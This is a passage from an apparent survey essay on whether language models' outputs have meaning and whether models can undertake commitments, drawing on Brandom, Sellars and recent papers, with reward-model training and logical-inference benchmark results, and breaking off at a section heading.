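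This explains why the outputs seem meaningful but not why the pretence works so well. Pretending that ants write English wouldn't teach anyone much zoology. The obvious explanation is that people who knew about bats wrote the model's training text, and other philosophers think this connection gives the outputs their meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the model is sensitive only to statistics. If a community wrote texts with the same statistics in a language with different meanings, a model trained on them would learn exactly the same weights. But Block and his double on Twin Earth are alike inside the head and still mean different liquids by "water", so a speaker can mean something definite even when what is inside the head doesn't determine that meaning.

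### Meaning without anyone's intention

Stone and Stojnić argue that an output can be meaningful without a communicative intention, using slips of the tongue as evidence. A quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae". She loses the point because what she said is false. The word "rats" kept its ordinary meaning even though she didn't intend to use it.

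Stone and Stojnić base their explanation on psychologists' models of speech. When a speaker wants to express a concept, the corresponding word becomes active in her mental vocabulary, along with related words, and the most active one drives what she says. Sometimes that is the wrong word, and she says "tennis bat" for "tennis racket". She has still used the word "bat", because its entry in her mental vocabulary drove her speech and a chain of earlier speakers connects that entry to the coining of the word. English has two words spelled "racket". One goes back through French games to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, and the other began as an imitation of a noise. Through training on text, a model comes to represent "racket" with one kind of vector when it appears near "tennis" and "serve", and another when it appears near "din" and "banging". Stone and Stojnić conclude that a model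 also selects English words, and that those words keep their meanings when it uses them, just as a chess program makes real moves without intending to follow the rules.

The slip is a serious problem for Hattiangadi and Schoubye. On their account, an implicit intention is the thought that leads to the speech. The contestant's thought was about cats, so she would have said something true. They could answer that her concept of a rat must also have become active, and that this counts as the intention. But then an implicit intention is hardly more than the selection of a word, and a model may well have one. The selection account also explains why Sita said something false about an animal, since the word for the animal drove her speech.

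Other examples from Stone and Stojnić prove less. A doctor sends a nurse the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm", which was meant for the doctor's child. A nurse who then carries out a test has understood the words correctly. But the doctor did intend to tell somebody something, and the quiz contestant was trying to speak English. These cases show that words can mean something other than what the speaker had in mind, but not that they could have a meaning if no one had anything in mind. A better example would be someone who mutters "The keys are in the drawer" while asleep. Most people would say that the sentence is English and that it is true if the keys are there, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye could call this ersatz meaning too.

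Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of language settle what pronouns refer to. People who read "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her" feel that the writer has mistakenly called Reagan "her", even though it would make perfect sense for Bush to worship Thatcher. The rule that matches the object of the second clause with the object of the first seems to override the sensible reading. This is good evidence that a speaker's intentions don't always determine what a pronoun refers to. But "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" has two readings. Liz may have joined in against Stanley, or she may have been retaliating against Phil. Each reading fixes who "him" is, but when a model writes the sentence, something still has to determine which reading it has.

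Grindrod leaves this problem open, though he mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later events, such as how the conversation continues, can help settle what an earlier word referred to. His main argument draws on two theories of language. Gareth Evans held that a community keeps up a *naming practice*, a body of information that it associates with each name. *Producers* deal with the named thing directly and can add to the information, while *consumers* only draw on it. We are all consumers of the name "Aristotle", yet we still refer to him. Grindrod thinks that models are consumers of every name they use. That is no longer quite true, since an AI agent that finds a fault in a program and names it has dealt with the fault directly. Grindrod's argument also omits Evans's condition that a speaker must intend to take part in the practice.

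Ruth Millikan's theory fits models better. She explains a word's meaning by its function, which is the effect on hearers that has led speakers to keep reproducing it. A particular use has that function because it descends from earlier uses, whatever the speaker is thinking. The ant's track has no such ancestry. A program that always prints the word most likely to follow the last one also copies words from people, but Grindrod argues that the words' functions play no part in its choice. A language model has analysed far more of what leads people to use a word, so the function helps to explain why it prints the word. There is no sharp line between the two programs, which makes meaning a matter of degree. An account of meaning can allow for degrees, but Grindrod would then have to say how much analysis is enough.

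The philosopher Pete Wolfendale compares the outputs of language models to rumours. According to Belshaw's *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*, Wolfendale accepts that models have no communicative goals, but points out that a rumour also comes from a diffuse social process, and that we can still interpret it, question it and trace it back. "The mayor is ill" may turn into "The mayor is dying" without anyone deciding to make that up. The comparison shows that a sentence can have content that nobody planned. It fits text that nobody meant less well, because everyone who passes on a rumour means what they say.

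### Agents in the full sense

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reject the claim that chatbots have no communicative intentions and hold that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs and desires. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France, and they think theorists should give these up only for very good reasons. They don't accept "it's just predicting text" as a good reason, because a system that predicts text could also understand it, in the same way that a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton and is also worth a hundred dollars. They don't accept the system's mistakes as a good reason either, because children also make things up and wander off mid-conversation, and nobody concludes that they have no minds.

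These replies are sound, but they only remove objections. The positive case depends on the observations, and people have made similar ones about much simpler programs. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA turned users' remarks into questions by matching patterns, and many users felt that it sympathised with them. The observations are stronger evidence now, because today's systems sustain the impression through long and difficult work, which ELIZA couldn't do. But Stone and Stojnić fairly complain that Cappelen and Dever don't say what a communicative intention would be if ChatGPT has one. Without such an account, it is hard to tell what would show that Cappelen and Dever were wrong.

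The disputants are often answering different questions.

| | Does the sentence mean anything? | Does the model mean anything by it? | Does the model understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | No | No | No |
| Grindrod | Yes | Leaves open | Leaves open |
| Stone and Stojnić | Yes | Doubt it | Don't assume it |
| Wolfendale | Yes, at least in part | No | Grants that it has no beliefs |
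| Cappelen and Dever | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What would settle it

Whether the sentence means anything depends mainly on whether each use of a word gets its meaning from an intention of whoever produces it. The quiz contestant's slip is evidence against this. A convincing example for it would be two uses of a word that had the same history and were selected by the same process, but differed in meaning only because the speakers had different intentions. Kripke's pet aardvark named Napoleon may look like such an example, but Stone and Stojnić reply that the owner has coined a new word that sounds like the emperor's name. They point out that "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" can't be about both the emperor and the pet.

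Researchers could test whether anything in a model settles the meaning of an ambiguous word by stopping the model just after it has written "A bat is stuck in the window" and having it continue a thousand times from that point. If half the continuations were about wildlife and half about cricket, nothing in the model would have settled which kind of bat it was, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye would be right about that sentence, unless later words can settle the meaning of earlier ones. If nearly all the continuations were about wildlife, and altering one internal state switched them to cricket, then something in the model would have selected the word for the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still say that this state represents only which words tend to occur together and has nothing to do with animals, but their argument would then depend on a claim about what the model's states represent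 rather than on the ambiguity of "bat".

Searle and Brandom can both say, without relying on the result, that "The capital of France is Paris" is a meaningful sentence when a chatbot prints it. For Searle, it has derived meaning, like a sentence in a phrase book. For Brandom, it has the role that English speakers' norms give it. They disagree about what would make it the model's own claim. Searle would require a mind whose states are about Paris without anyone having to interpret them that way. Brandom would require a speaker whom others could hold to what it had said.

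## Whether a language model can undertake a commitment

Suppose a chatbot says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The user objects that it is Canberra, and the chatbot agrees and apologises. A person who did the same would have withdrawn one commitment and undertaken another. Leighton, who gives this example, denies that the chatbot has done either, though it has produced the right words. Poibeau points out in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* that a model may refer to Australia successfully and still produce falsehoods about it, which is a reason to ask about commitment as well as reference.

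Philosophers who start from norms of use disagree about whether a language model can undertake a commitment. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, uses Brandom's theory to argue that it can. "The space of reasons" is Sellars's name for the domain in which people justify what they say. Marchettoni holds that an AI system can enter it if it can play the game of giving and asking for reasons, regardless of how complex its network is. Tinto (2026), in *Beyond Observable Performance*, holds that linguistic competence requires taking part in a community's normative practices, so performing well is not enough. Both require participation, but they disagree about whether playing the game well counts as participating.

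### Brandom's theory inside a Transformer

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue in detail for describing text-only models in Brandom's terms. They say one attraction of his theory is that it treats norms as more basic than minds, so they can apply it without settling whether a model has intentions or consciousness. They look for inference, substitution and anaphora in the way Transformers work.

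Arai and Tsugawa's example of inference is the step from "A is an apple" to "A is a fruit". Older AI programs used rules of logic written by programmers, and needed the further premise that all apples are fruit. A language model learns the step from text without being given the premise, so Arai and Tsugawa count it as a material inference. The model resembles Brandom's child, who infers from rain that the streets are wet before learning the word "if". But people also write that black is due after five reds at roulette, and a model can learn that mistaken inference in the same way. Learning from text explains which inferences a model tends to make, whereas Brandom's theory is about which inferences are correct.

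They concede that models don't match Brandom's account of substitution. He defines names as expressions that speakers can substitute for one another in both directions, and a model doesn't identify names by testing for this. They concede more than they need to, because children don't learn names by running this test either. Brandom's definition describes what names do in inferences, so a model should be judged by whether it accepts the right substitutions.

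For anaphora, Arai and Tsugawa put the sentence "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy" through BERT, an early Transformer that processes a whole sentence at once. BERT has 144 attention heads, each of which computes its own attention weights. One head linked "it" strongly to "that" and "pig", and Arai and Tsugawa conclude that BERT was identifying what the pronoun refers to. They also mention *induction heads*, which continue repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next.

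One sentence and one head are weak evidence, because for almost any two words, some of the 144 heads will link them. An induction head relies on a repeated token, and "it" doesn't repeat "pig", so other parts of the network would have to connect the two first. Brandom also requires more than a link between the words. Whoever says "it must be happy" is committed to "that pig must be happy", and if the animal is really a wild boar, both claims are still about that boar. To test whether attention supports such inferences, researchers could alter the information that passes from "pig" to "it" and check whether the model's conclusions about "it" change accordingly. If they did, attention would help produce the right inferences, but the result wouldn't explain what makes them right. To explain that, Arai and Tsugawa turn to the ratings people give to models' replies.

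### Whether a rating is a sanction

To train a model on people's preferences between pairs of replies, developers first train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict those preferences by giving each reply a score. If *d* is the score of the preferred reply minus the score of the other, the reward model's error for that pair is

−ln σ(*d*), where σ(*d*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*))

The error is 0.31 if the preferred reply scores 2 and the other scores 1, and 1.31 if the scores are reversed. Once the reward model predicts people's choices well, developers use it to train the language model. The language model gets a reward for high-scoring replies and a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

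Arai and Tsugawa hold that this feedback is the basis for calling a chatbot's sentences correct or incorrect, and that a bad rating works as a sanction of the kind Brandom describes. They extend the point to training in which models rate one another's replies without human involvement. The comparison with sanctions has some force, because a rater who marks down a false reply may well think the model shouldn't have given it, and the rating makes similar replies less likely.

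But a rating provides less information than a sanction, because it shows which reply people preferred, not whether either was acceptable. If one reply gives Australia's capital as Sydney and the other as Melbourne, one is still rated higher, though both are wrong. The reward model's training error depends only on the difference between the two replies' scores, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same error as scores of 2 and 1. Developers could make ratings more like sanctions in this respect by having raters mark errors outright.

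Arai and Tsugawa could not so easily remove the problem of mistaken raters. Suppose most raters believe that the capital is Sydney and prefer replies that agree with them. We would say they had rated the replies wrongly, but they can't be wrong if their preferences determine which replies are correct. Brandom's example of the hut and the leaf raised the same problem, which is why he says that an offence makes punishment *right* and not just likely. Arai and Tsugawa therefore avoid regularism about the model only by accepting it about the raters.

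They know that Brandom is wary of reducing norms to natural facts, and they suggest that the same practice may look different from inside and outside. Participants follow its norms, while an observer can describe the participants' behavior as a set of dispositions. That may be true of human practices, but it doesn't help here, because only participants have the inside view, and we want to know whether the model is a participant.

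A rating also arrives after the conversation has ended. Nobody asks the model to withdraw what it said, and a user who has already acted on the false reply never learns of the rating. The user who objects "No, it's Canberra" comes closer to imposing a sanction in Brandom's sense. The objection challenges a particular claim and calls for an answer, and the user may then be less willing to rely on the chatbot's next claim.

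The problem of mistaken raters also arises in Arai and Tsugawa's account of truth. They adopt a *consensus theory*, on which a community of speakers determines what is true, and they count Brandom among its defenders. They adopt it because a text-only model has access to the facts only through people, who can change what it learns. If someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-coloured", the model would probably repeat the new sentence. That shows how much the model depends on its sources, but the sentence would still be false.

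Brandom would agree that it was false. He rejects accounts on which the community sets the standard, because they make the community infallible. And on his account of the word "true", which Arai and Tsugawa themselves describe, someone who says "That is true" about the sentence has made a claim about apples, not about what people agree on. They acknowledge that Brandom's later view, that the world itself has a conceptual structure, is hard to combine with their own. Most of their comparison between his semantics and the workings of a Transformer doesn't depend on the consensus theory, so they could give up the theory and keep that part of the comparison.

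### Patterns, rules and children

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, starts from the same theory but reaches the opposite conclusion. Sambrotta accepts the original article's application of Brandom's argument against regularism to language models. A model's outputs conform to patterns that look like rules of inference, but conforming to a pattern is not the same as following a rule. Sambrotta argues that further training on human feedback doesn't change this, because the norms that guide it remain "fundamentally statistical" and concern which words tend to follow which. A child, by contrast, learns from people who correct her and treat her as having undertaken a commitment that she must answer for.

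"Which words tend to follow which" describes the first stage of training well. It fits less well when a program rewards the model for writing code that runs or answering a mathematics problem correctly, however unusual its words. This training is still statistical in the sense that it changes probabilities. But at that level of description, a child's learning is a change in the connections between her neurons, and nobody thinks this prevents her from learning rules. Brandom argues that no regularity in behaviour amounts to a norm by itself. This is as true of people as of machines, so his argument can't show that people follow norms and models don't.

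Sellars's account of how children learn a language makes the comparison closer. He calls what training first produces *pattern-governed behaviour*, according to Janović and Babič (2026) in *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI*. A child moves from "It has been raining" to "The streets are wet" because people who have mastered the rules reinforced that response, not because she recognises a norm.

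Janović and Babič set Brandom's version aside because it takes norms as basic, while they want to know where norms come from. They use Horwich's account, in which a word gets its meaning from an idealised law that explains how people use it. They distinguish a speaker who knowingly applies a rule, one who follows a rule without being able to state it, and something that only behaves as if it followed a rule, as the Earth does when it orbits the Sun. Training seems to build Horwich's law into a model, which suggests that the model follows rules it can't state. They hesitate because bees also dance according to a pattern, which comes from their genes.

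Horwich once suggested that following a rule might also require correcting oneself, by acting against one's first inclination. Janović and Babič think that a chatbot revises its answer only when someone prompts it. This no longer describes the leading systems well. Models that reason in writing before they answer often abandon a line of thought that nobody has questioned, and a coding agent changes its program after a test fails. Janović and Babič mention in a note that a model may already have corrected itself during training, but they add a more important difference, which is that a child who adopts a norm also learns to react when the norm is broken.

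They don't think chatbots count as evidence for Horwich's theory, but they expect the theory to become easier to accept as robots with sensors learn to use language in response to their surroundings.

The ability to object to mistakes separates a beginner from a full participant. A two-year-old may use "dog" correctly for months before she corrects her father for calling a fox a dog. Her parents treat her as a speaker during those months, partly because they expect her to become one. Sambrotta can therefore say that a beginner doesn't yet follow norms, and the argument excludes no human adult. But current models also point out contradictions in what users write and object to false premises in their questions. Adults' objections follow patterns too, so a critic who dismisses the model's objections as patterns has to find something else that the model lacks, either in itself or in its relations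 with other people.

### Sanctions without suffering

Undertaking a commitment may require the ability to suffer. When researchers began to list ChatGPT as a co-author of their papers, the journal *Nature* and two publishing-ethics bodies called for a ban, arguing that the program can't take responsibility for what it writes. They allowed that it might still make a real contribution. Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs*, argues that these two positions are inconsistent. Only someone who takes responsibility for claims can master a language, so a program that can't take responsibility has made no scientific claim either. Responsibility, in turn, depends on sanctions, such as the anger we direct at a roommate who eats our leftovers. According to Sambrotta, machines can't appreciate anything as a punishment or a reward, so we can't hold them responsible.

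This is a good reason to think that we can't punish a machine, but Brandom's sanctions don't have to hurt. When the villagers stop running to the boy who cries wolf, they change what his cries entitle them to conclude, whatever he feels about it. An editor can do the same to a model by refusing to print its claims without a check. The definitions of commitment and entitlement also don't mention feelings or consciousness, which leaves room for *sapience without sentience*, a system that has concepts and gives reasons but isn't aware of anything. Sambrotta's commentary cites Simonelli's 2026 paper of that title as a proposal of this kind. Sambrotta replies that even if concepts don't require consciousness, they require normative accountability, and that models have none.

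The boy who cried wolf has something to lose, though, because he needs to be believed when a wolf does come. Losing its standing is hardly a sanction on a system if the loss makes no difference to anything the system is trying to do, as with a chatbot that answers one question and stops. But an agent with a week's work ahead of it may be unable to finish if the people and programs around it stop accepting its reports. A system needs a goal for the sanction to matter, but it isn't obvious that it needs to feel anything.

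### Responding to norms and owning them

Leighton thinks that models are sensitive to norms but not responsible under them. Suppose a user asks what Paris is known for, and then explains that she meant Paris, Texas. The chatbot responds to a norm of conversation when it apologises and tells her about that town's replica Eiffel Tower. Responsible speakers would also recognise their claims as their own commitments, understand the reasons they give as a defence of those claims, and bear the consequences if the claims turned out to be false. Leighton calls a model's sentences "commitment-apt", meaning that they can function as claims in a conversation, although any commitment belongs to the people involved.

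Leighton's evidence is what happens when the user starts again. Having apologised for "Sydney", the model may give the same answer in a new conversation. It may also reason its way to the conclusion that some action is right, and in another conversation to the conclusion that it is wrong, without any pressure to reconcile the two. Written reasoning and stored memories don't help, in Leighton's view, because they only give the model more text to work with. To be responsible for its reasoning, a system would have to

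1. identify its earlier reasoning as its own,
2. treat that reasoning as a commitment that limits what it can go on to say, and
3. deal with any conflict by defending, revising or retracting something.

Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, looked for something similar by questioning one system. He treated its first answer as a set of commitments, then asked it to suppose an empirical finding that conflicted with one of its premises. It remained coherent and could talk about revising its view, but it didn't clearly withdraw any of those commitments. One case can't establish much about other models, but it shows a way to look for ownership in what a system says.

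Leighton's standard is higher than Brandom's in one respect. The man who accepted a shilling from the recruiting officer had enlisted, whether or not he recognised it. Leighton could reply that the man was at least able to recognise it the next morning, when someone explained. It is reasonable to require that ability, but it concerns what a speaker can do when challenged, not an awareness that accompanies each claim.

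Leighton also describes the gap both as a conceptual difference that no better training will overcome and as a feature of present designs that implies nothing about what artificial systems could achieve. These descriptions don't fit together well, and the second is more plausible. Responding to a norm is conceptually different from owning it, but whether a particular system owns a norm depends on what that system does, and the three conditions describe things that a system might come to do.

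The new conversation also makes it unclear whom the commitments would belong to. The same weights may be producing thousands of conversations at once. If the speaker is the set of weights, it often contradicts itself, for example by answering "Canberra" to one user and "Sydney" to another. If each conversation has its own speaker, the two answers are a disagreement between different speakers. But each speaker is gone once its conversation ends, so scorekeepers can't hold it to its claims later. A system that kept a lasting record of its own claims and consulted it in every conversation would be a better candidate than either.

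Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that what language models lack lies outside the machine. When people talk with a model, only the people enforce standards of correctness and are accountable, and the model's output counts for something only if they take it up. On this view, to undertake a commitment is to occupy a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and where you bear the consequences of losing your entitlement. No behaviour can show that a system occupies such a position, so more capable models wouldn't change Fenoglio's conclusion. Fenoglio extends the argument to experiments in which groups of interacting models develop shared conventions, holding that these are only stable patterns until people treat them as norms. Arai and Tsugawa, by contrast, see a normative practice even where models rate one another without human involvement.

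Unlike the argument about patterns, this gives the critic a difference between a model and an adult that doesn't depend on how either works inside. Position clearly matters in other cases. If an actor says "I now pronounce you husband and wife" on stage, nobody is married, however well he says it.

Having a position can't be enough to make a commitment, however. If a town appointed a parrot as mayor, the parrot would still make no promises to the voters, because it couldn't respond if they challenged it. A speaker needs both a position and the abilities to fill it, so Leighton and Fenoglio each describe part of what a commitment requires. Fenoglio's view also implies that a change in human institutions might give a system the position it lacks, and Fenoglio leaves this possibility open.

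### Who answers for a false claim

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether a museum is open on Mondays. The chatbot says yes, so she travels for two hours and finds the museum closed. Sambrotta's commentary compares several philosophical accounts of what the chatbot did, which have different implications for who should be accountable to her for the mistake.

The simplest account is that the chatbot made an assertion. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, in *AI Assertion* (2023), set two conditions for this: the output must have the function of describing something, and others must be able to sanction whatever produced it. A chatbot that developers have trained to give accurate opening hours plausibly meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on what counts as a sanction. If it meets both, the model itself has told the woman something false and owes her an answer. It can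 give reasons or withdraw the claim, but it can't refund her fare, so someone else would have to pay, as parents pay for a window their child has broken. Sambrotta holds that even a system that met both conditions would not be making assertions unless it also responded to norms of inference.

Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne argue in *Chatting with Bots* (2024) that chatbots make *proto-assertions*, which fall between asserting and not asserting, as a small child does while still learning what it is to make a claim. If a three-year-old wrongly says that the museum is open, we blame the adults who let a visitor rely on her. By analogy, the model would bear a little of the responsibility for what it says, and its maker and user would bear the rest. Sambrotta objects that a child partly grasps the norms of inference, while a model responds only to statistical ones. That objection assumes that a system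 trained by statistical methods can't be sensitive to inference, which is the point in dispute. The analogy is weak for a different reason. A child's abilities develop roughly together, whereas a chatbot that can construct a legal argument may have no record of what it told the same person yesterday, so it isn't at an early stage of the same development.

On another account, the chatbot speaks for someone else. When a recorded voice announces that a train is late, the railway company has made the claim. The clearest of all the cases is a chatbot on the museum's own website, where the museum has likewise told the woman that it is open and must answer for that claim. But when she asks a general-purpose chatbot, nobody has the museum's role. The developer has never considered the museum's opening hours, and she can hardly have made the claim to herself. Sambrotta rejects the account for ordinary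 conversations because they have no identifiable principal for the chatbot to speak for. If she forwards the answer to a friend without comment, however, she has made the claim, and the friend can complain to her if it is wrong.

Fintan Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) proposes that users are engaged in make-believe. People sometimes pretend in order to learn about something real. To help a friend find a star, I may tell her to look at the tip of the Great Bear's tail, though neither of us thinks there is a bear. In the same way, the woman treats the output as if somebody had told her the opening hours, because this is a convenient way to get information from the system. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also appeal to pretence, but they think that readers pretend the words have a meaning. One can instead accept that the words have their usual meaning and hold that only the speaker is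 imaginary. On Mallory's account, nobody has asserted anything to the woman, so nobody is responsible as the speaker. The difficulty is that many users don't know they are pretending. My friend knows there is no bear, but a user may be serious when she complains that the chatbot lied to her.

Sambrotta accepts much of this and calls the outputs *degenerate speech acts*. They have the form of assertions, but there is no speaker who could take on the responsibilities of asserting something, just as the actor on stage has no authority to marry anyone. The term classifies the outputs well, but it doesn't help the woman decide whom to complain to.

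Applied to the museum, the accounts give these answers.

| What the chatbot did | Who answers as the speaker |
|---|---|
| It made an assertion | The model |
| It made a proto-assertion | The model, to a small extent |
| It spoke for a principal | The museum, if the chatbot is the museum's; otherwise nobody |
| It served as a prop in make-believe | Nobody |
| It produced a degenerate speech act | Nobody |

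Someone can be to blame for a false statement even if nobody is committed to it. The maker of a faulty thermometer is responsible for the wrong reading without having claimed that it was 20 degrees outside. Leighton divides this kind of responsibility among three parties. Developers answer for how they train a model and whether they disclose its limitations, the companies that deploy it for where they use it and with what safeguards, and users for checking what they rely on. The woman may therefore have a complaint against the developer, and may also be to blame herself for not looking at the museum's website. But neither she nor the developer can defend the claim that the museum is open on Mondays or take it back, as a speaker does. At the moment only the chatbot does anything of that sort, and the inferentialists disagree about whether it counts.

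### What would change the verdict

Sambrotta allows in a 2023 paper that future systems might become agents with rights and responsibilities. Suppose an AI agent maintains a widely used piece of software under the same name for years. It records its claims, such as "Version 4 fixes the fault", and consults the record before making new ones. When a claim turns out to be false, it withdraws the claim without being asked and informs everyone who relied on it. Other maintainers can challenge it. If it answers badly, they start checking its reports before accepting them, which slows its work, but it can win back their trust by giving better reasons.

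Such an agent would meet Leighton's three conditions, and its colleagues would have given it a position of the kind Fenoglio describes. It would lose something when sanctioned, whether or not it could suffer. People also stop trusting a faulty instrument, but the agent, unlike the instrument, could contest the decision. Most of the technical parts already exist, since current agents can keep notes and consult them later. The main thing missing is a practice in which people challenge the agent and let its later standing depend on how it answers.

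Whether the agent or the company behind it is answerable would depend on how people treated them. If the company could replace the agent with a different one under the same name, and everyone carried on as before, the standing would belong to the company, as a brand's reputation does. If the maintainers insisted that the new agent earn their trust from the beginning, and did not transfer the old agent's record to it, they would be keeping score on the agent. In both cases the company might be liable for damages, as an employer can be for what an employee says.

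People could also refuse to treat an AI system as undertaking commitments. A law might count everything the system outputs as a statement by its operator. The system would then have no recognised standing as a speaker, whatever it could do. But on Brandom's account, a community can be wrong about who has undertaken which commitments. A court that refuses to hear certain people's testimony doesn't stop them from making claims. If an AI system met challenges, withdrew errors and kept its claims consistent as well as the speakers we hold to their word, we would need a reason to treat it differently, and "it is only a machine" would not be one. Fenoglio is right that no behaviour could prove that a system has a place in our practice, but its behaviour could still be the best evidence about whether it ought to have one.

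## What tests of models' inferences and commitments show

About fifteen years before ChatGPT, Brandom (2007) suggested which behaviour to look at when judging whether a system belongs in our conversations. *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism* accepts the Turing test. If nobody could tell something from a human speaker, however long and varied the conversation, Brandom sees no point in insisting that it wasn't really talking. He doubts, though, that a program could pass this test.

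### Whether talking breaks down into simpler abilities

Some abilities consist of simpler ones. Anyone who can multiply and subtract can do long division by following a recipe, and children learn to multiply and subtract before they can divide. Wiggling a finger is different, because there is nothing else we do in order to do it. Brandom asks which kind of ability talking is. A program is a recipe for combining simple operations, so he takes the claim that a program could talk to mean that

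1. a recipe can combine certain simpler abilities into the ability to talk, and
2. something that can't talk could have each of those simpler abilities.

This version of the question doesn't depend on whether thinking consists in manipulating symbols, which is the claim that Searle attacks.

Brandom's doubt concerns what speakers do when they learn something new. If Anna hears that the museum is closed on Mondays, she should drop her plan to go there on Monday and keep her belief that Paris is in France. But almost any belief can bear on any other, given the right background. Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. When the fridge comes on, every particle in the floor under Anna becomes a fridgeon. She should ignore this when she wonders whether the floor will hold her, unless, for example, someone has wired the fridge to a bomb in the cellar.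 This difficulty is a form of the *frame problem*, which *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) traces to John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who asked how a program can deal efficiently with all the facts that an action leaves unchanged.

A dog can't ignore fridgeons, because it can't think about them. Only speakers need to ignore such things, so Brandom thinks it unlikely that a recipe could produce the ability to ignore them from abilities that non-speakers have. He says this argument isn't conclusive. One step in it is doubtful, because perhaps speakers, like the dog, never think of most of these properties. We would then have to explain only how the rare relevant one comes to mind.

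Brandom explains how infants learn to talk by arguing that training can lead from one ability to another even if no recipe connects them. Language models complicate this contrast between training and recipes. Developers train them, and nobody could have written down the weights in advance. But the finished model is a program, and a pocket calculator could do each step of its arithmetic. If a model can revise its commitments as speakers do, that ability breaks down into simpler ones, even though it took training to find the recipe.

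Frápolli and Wischin asked Brandom about neural networks in *From Conceptual Content in Big Apes and AI* (2019). He called revisable inference the biggest technical challenge for AI and said it wasn't clear whether networks would be good at it. He saw no reason in principle why a computer couldn't join our conversations, and rejected the view, which he attributes to Searle, that intelligence requires sentience. He thought it would be much harder for computers to give meanings to messages they exchanged only among themselves.

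Researchers can measure four things that matter on this account: whether a model draws good inferences and rejects bad ones, whether it stays consistent, whether it also withdraws a claim's consequences when it withdraws the claim, and whether the reasons it gives are the ones that produced its answer.

### Drawing inferences and refusing them

The PrOntoQA test generates true-or-false problems from invented rules. McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, tracked the leading models' scores on it for eighteen months. They used a version that includes irrelevant statements and rules that contradict ordinary knowledge. A problem might state that every cat is a reptile, that every reptile has six legs and that Felix is a cat, and ask whether Felix has six legs. To answer "true", a model has to reason from the rules and ignore what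 it has learned about cats. When the researchers simply asked the question, the models scored as follows on about 300 problems, where guessing would score 50%.

| Date | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | GPT-3 47%, Gemini 48%, GPT-4 83% |
| September 2024 | Llama 3.1 73%, Claude 83%, GPT-4o 93% |
| June 2025 | DeepSeek R1 94%, o3 97%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 99% |

In 2023 GPT-4 usually replied with a single word, but it reached 98.7% when the prompt taught it to work backwards from the question. Much of the later improvement therefore came from models writing out their steps without being told to. The problems were new, and when the 2025 models answered correctly, they had nearly always written down every step that the proof required. The study's title says that models "imitate" reasoning, but the answers don't show whether the models were imitating these inferences or drawing them.

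Models have since gone far beyond such exercises. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. The company's announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Formal inference is no longer the weak point. (In 2023 researchers described a "reversal curse": a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often couldn't tell them that B is A. This looked like a failure to treat names as Brandom says speakers do, but it is now part of the history of the subject.)

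Models can still fail on long chains of easy steps when they have to answer in one go. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, gave eight models sets of rules and facts and asked whether a conclusion followed. GPT-5.5 did well on chains of up to 16 steps but fell to 67% at 20, and most of the others were no better than chance beyond 10. As the chains grew, many models answered more often that the conclusion didn't follow. An ordinary logic program solves the largest problem in half a second. The models plainly know what "if" means, since they are nearly perfect on short chains, but they fail to keep track of thousands of lines.

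Brandom cares at least as much about inferences that depend on what words mean. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (2026) shows how to test them. For example, a red car is a car, a vehicle and a red vehicle. A small elephant is an elephant and an animal, but not a small animal. The grammar is the same in both cases, so a model must treat "small" differently from "red" to reject only the last inference. It must also learn that "trenchcoat" names a kind of coat, while "turncoat" does not.

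Such tests need an answer key, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) objects to keys that record only what most people say. These keys show how people infer, but not which inferences are correct. If most people thought that black was due after five reds at roulette, a model would lose marks for correctly disagreeing.

Other researchers look for inference inside the model. In *The Geometry of Reasoning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write out 30 patterns of argument, each 8 to 16 steps long, on 20 topics, such as weather and sport, in four languages. They fed the texts to small open models and recorded an average internal vector for each step. They then compared texts by these vectors and, separately, by the change from each vector to the next. A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that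 their directions are unrelated. These are the average similarities for the model Qwen3 0.6B.

| Texts that share | Vectors | Changes between steps |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern of argument | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| A topic | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| A language | 0.85 | 0.08 |

The vectors mostly reflect the language of the text, while the changes reflect the argument more than anything else. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the steps, the figure fell from 0.17 to 0.02. They conclude that models have absorbed logical structure and can genuinely understand language.

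The first conclusion is plausible, though 0.17 is a weak similarity. Texts with the same pattern also share a sequence of sentence types, such as a conditional followed by a denial, and this may explain the similarity. A better control would make an argument invalid by changing one step while keeping its "ifs" and "nots" in place. The conclusion about understanding goes too far, because the models only processed the arguments, and nobody tested whether the geometry helps a model tell a good inference from a bad one.

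### Saying the same thing twice

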